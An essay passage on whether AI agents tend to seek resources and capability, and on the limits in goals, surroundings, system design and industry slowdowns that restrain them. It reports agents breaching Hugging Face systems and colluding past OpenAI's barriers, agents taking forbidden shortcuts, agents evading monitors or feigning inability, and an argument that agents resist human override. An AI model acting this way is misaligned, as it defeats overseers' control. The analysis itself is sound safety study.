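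Omohundro's claim is less exposed to this problem because he made an exception only for drives that someone explicitly counteracts. If an advanced agent ignored easy chances to gain resources when nobody had restrained it, that would be evidence against his claim, but not against a version that counts a lack of interest as a constraint.

According to the philosophers Pietroski and Rey, whose answer the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, anyone who asserts a hedged law commits to naming the interfering factor each time the law fails. The factor should also be something others can check. If an agent never rents a server, saying "it must have been constrained" explains nothing, but others can check a claim that its account had no means of payment.

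A stricter test is to name the constraint beforehand and predict what the agent will do with and without it. Someone might predict that an agent on a fixed budget will buy no extra computing power, but will buy some once its owner lifts the limit. If it buys nothing in either case, the budget wasn't holding it back, and the prediction has failed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test. They blocked the proper way to finish a job, and agents took forbidden shortcuts more often.

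The result also depends on what "tend to" means. On one philosophical account, a claim that something tends to happen describes a disposition, so a heavy weight tends to break a thin thread even while a magnet holds the weight up. On another, it describes what normally happens. On the first reading, an agent whose constraints keep it from ever gaining capability is consistent with the thesis, as long as it would gain capability without them. On the second, thousands of such agents would refute the thesis. Someone deciding whether to remove the constraints needs to know about the disposition, while a forecaster needs to know how many agents will be constrained.

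### Limits in the agent's goal

In the work-or-invest example, an agent has ten periods and can spend each one working or raising its capability by 50 per cent. If its goal is open-ended, it should spend most periods investing. Suppose instead that it needs only 5 units of output and works in whole periods.

| Periods of investing | Capability afterwards | Periods of work needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
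| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1 | 6 |

The agent finishes in five periods whether it invests for four of them or not at all. Investing for four would make it about five times as capable, but the extra capability is no use to it once the job is done. Even a slight disadvantage to investing is therefore enough to make it start work at once. However, a target restrains the agent only if the target is small compared with what the agent can already do. With a target of 20 units, the agent could not finish within its ten periods without investing.

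Risk can also stop an agent whose goal is open-ended. Let each investment carry a chance *p* of losing everything. The expected output after *k* investments is then

(1 − *p*)^*k* × (10 − *k*) × 1.5^*k*.

One investment gives 13.5(1 − *p*), which is more than the 10 units the agent gets by working throughout only if *p* is below about 0.26. Longer investment requires a slightly lower risk. When *p* is 0.2, an agent that cares only about average output should invest for four periods, which raises its expected output to 12.4 but leaves a 59 per cent chance of ending with nothing. If the agent instead values output by its square root, so that four times as much output is only twice as good, the limit on *p* for one investment falls from about 0.26 to about 0.14. A dislike of risk doesn't always favour restraint, though, because an agent that expects to lose everything without more resources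 may gather them as insurance.

The agent might also be impatient, or might count the side effects of each investment as a loss. For each of these constraints, the table gives the threshold beyond which the agent should not invest at all, over the original ten periods and over twenty.

| Constraint | Limit with ten periods | Limit with twenty periods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing everything at each investment | Above 26% | Above 30% |
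| Value of each period's output relative to the period before | Below 67% | Below 67% |
| Loss the agent assigns to the side effects of each investment | Above 5.9 units | Above 173 units |

A longer horizon barely affects the first two limits, but it multiplies the third by about thirty. A developer who relied on a fixed penalty for side effects would have to make it much larger for agents with longer tasks.

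One reply is that an agent can never be certain it has met its target, so it may keep acquiring the means to make sure, like Yudkowsky and Soares's machine that keeps checking whether the car is red. Suppose the agent values success at 100 and sees a 1 per cent chance that it has failed, which each check halves. The first check is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, and so on. If each check uses resources the agent values at 0.01, it should stop after six. It should go on for ever only if checking uses nothing it values. The reply is therefore strongest for an agent that ignores the resources it uses, perhaps because somebody else pays for its computing power.

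In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a narrow goal can lead to an enormous subgoal. A machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. This goal is narrow in subject but demands the highest possible performance. Beating a beginner is an equally narrow goal, but a laptop is enough to achieve it.

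### Dividing the work among systems

Drexler proposes giving AI systems tasks of limited scope and duration. His example is Google's translation system, whose task ends when it has translated the sentence, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Gathering resources for the future would waste effort on such a task. Developers who train for efficiency would tend to remove both the wasteful actions and any planning that doesn't serve the task.

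Larger projects need a division of labour like the one in the flood-barrier example. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, each assignment has a budget and a deadline, so doing it well means using fewer resources. The plan can include a procedure for changing it, so no system has a reason to defend the original version.

This arrangement limits individual systems but not the overall growth of capability. Drexler expects an economy of such systems to keep improving its technology and acquiring resources through competition. He compares these trends to tropisms, a plant's automatic movements towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent.

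The systems might cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler thinks this unlikely if there are many of them with different histories and purposes, if they cannot see most of one another's actions, and if any one critic can expose the scheme. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were numerous, but otherwise they worked under nearly the opposite conditions. They were similar, met on a message board they could all read, and carried on when some of them left. The incident doesn't refute Drexler's design, but OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart, so systems designed to be separate may not be separate in practice.

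Other researchers want to avoid agents altogether where they can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting on it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To stop the system from influencing events through its forecasts, its operators could ask what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. They could also set its training objective so that nothing it causes in the real world affects its score.

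More computing power should make a Scientist AI more accurate, so the design allows competence to grow but is meant to remove any reason for the system to seek it. Bengio and colleagues' proposal is still a research plan, and it is not yet known whether a very competent predictor would stay free of goals. As with Christiano's question-answering system, a Scientist AI could also become part of an agent if other software kept asking it what to do and acted on the answers.

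Both proposals face the objection that customers pay for autonomy. Someone who wants their accounts done doesn't want a list of probabilities, and a company may not want to approve every step of a project. Drexler argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value because a collection of services could do the same work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on building such agents. Companies can be wrong about what customers need, but their choice is evidence that being practical won't be enough for Drexler's safer arrangement to prevail.

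Bengio and colleagues partly meet the objection by suggesting that a Scientist AI could supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. They also suggest giving agents narrower knowledge, fewer permitted actions and shorter planning horizons. Each of these restrictions makes the agent less useful for some jobs, so a developer who kept it would lose some sales.

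### Limits in the agent's surroundings

The laws of physics limit computing, but an agent far below that limit can still gain capability. The owners of chips and power stations could constrain it sooner. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI relies on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrain it. An automated researcher may also run short of chips for its experiments, as in the models of an intelligence explosion.

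The need for human consent can act like the risk in the investment example. Suppose people shut an agent down whenever they catch it taking resources without permission. If they catch 30 per cent of attempts, the agent does better to spend all ten periods working. If the agent becomes stealthier and they catch only 10 per cent, its best plan is to invest for seven periods. This constraint therefore weakens as the agent becomes more competent, unless monitoring improves. The agent could also ask for permission, and if its owner agrees to each request, it can gain capability without this risk.

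Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to overrule an agent is a constant disadvantage to any agent that is sure of its goal and sees no benefit in correction, since people might revoke the goal at any time. Such an agent has an incentive to make an override less likely, if it can do so without giving up too much. It might obey so reliably that nobody wants to intervene, make itself indispensable, or influence the people in charge. The last two would increase its power. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal and regards human correction as useful information, and Clark accepts that people dispute how common the first kind of agent will be.

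Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, are more optimistic about outside control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from the AI Futures Project, attributes to them the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control can reduce the risk sufficiently even without alignment. If they are right, an agent could become much more competent while its power stayed small. For example, a system might plan payments better than any accountant but gain no power from this if only a person could release the money.

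The agents in the Hugging Face incident got past several barriers that OpenAI had built, which is evidence against relying on such barriers. But OpenAI's later tests support outside control, since the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make similar behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. Both results concern present models. Omohundro's warning that a clever enough agent will treat a barrier as a problem to solve concerns later models, and neither side has direct evidence about those.

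Some kinds of capability can make an agent's position worse. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, points out that people trust one another partly because of what they can't do. It is easier to believe someone who is bad at hiding their feelings, and to predict someone who can't easily change character. An employer might likewise choose a human accountant over a very capable AI because the human couldn't hack into the accounts, in which case an agent that wanted the job would be better off without that skill.

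This constraint matters only when an agent has to deal with others. Grace knows of no case where an agent alone in the universe would benefit from being less capable. The constraint applies to particular skills, such as lying smoothly or breaking into computers, so an agent could avoid these and still improve at others, such as accounting. It also depends on what the employer believes, because an agent that convincingly pretended it couldn't hack could get the job and keep the skill. Employers would presumably want to test the agent for this reason.

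Rivals can discourage an agent from gaining capability or push it to gain more. Investment is riskier if rivals retaliate or seize what the agent gathers. But if rivals are growing, an agent that doesn't grow may soon lose what it has, and AI developers face the same pressure to keep up.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers can slow the growth of capability by delaying the next model. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, calls this capability restraint. A company ahead of its rivals can delay its next model and use the time to work on safety, but only until they catch up. A longer slowdown requires other companies, and eventually other countries, to join in.

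People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks avoiding a race may be easier than that. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to the country, its own world order is worth 100, its rival's 50 and a shared one 75, and that each side is equally likely to win a race. The country's expected values are then as follows.

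| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 35 |

The country should go slowly if its rival goes slowly and rush if its rival rushes, so trust could be enough to keep both slow. Carlsmith adds that trust won't be enough if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless.

AI companies had begun to try restraint by late 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which notes that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

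Anthropic announced a slowdown on 30 November without any such incident. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

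By Amodei's account, an American company rarely leads the others by more than a few months, so a six-week delay is a large part of its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company delays one training run but continues its other research, so it loses little of the progress that would have gone into later models.

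Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This more directly restricts the use of one gain in capability to produce the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated the effect of a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
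|---|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months later; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | 126 days later |

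The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which he thinks would probably require an agreement with China.

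None of these measures directly stops an agent already in use from gathering money, tools or access. They are also hard to verify from outside. After earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished the first stage of training for some models and moved on to the next as usual. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, and they are better placed than the public to find out.
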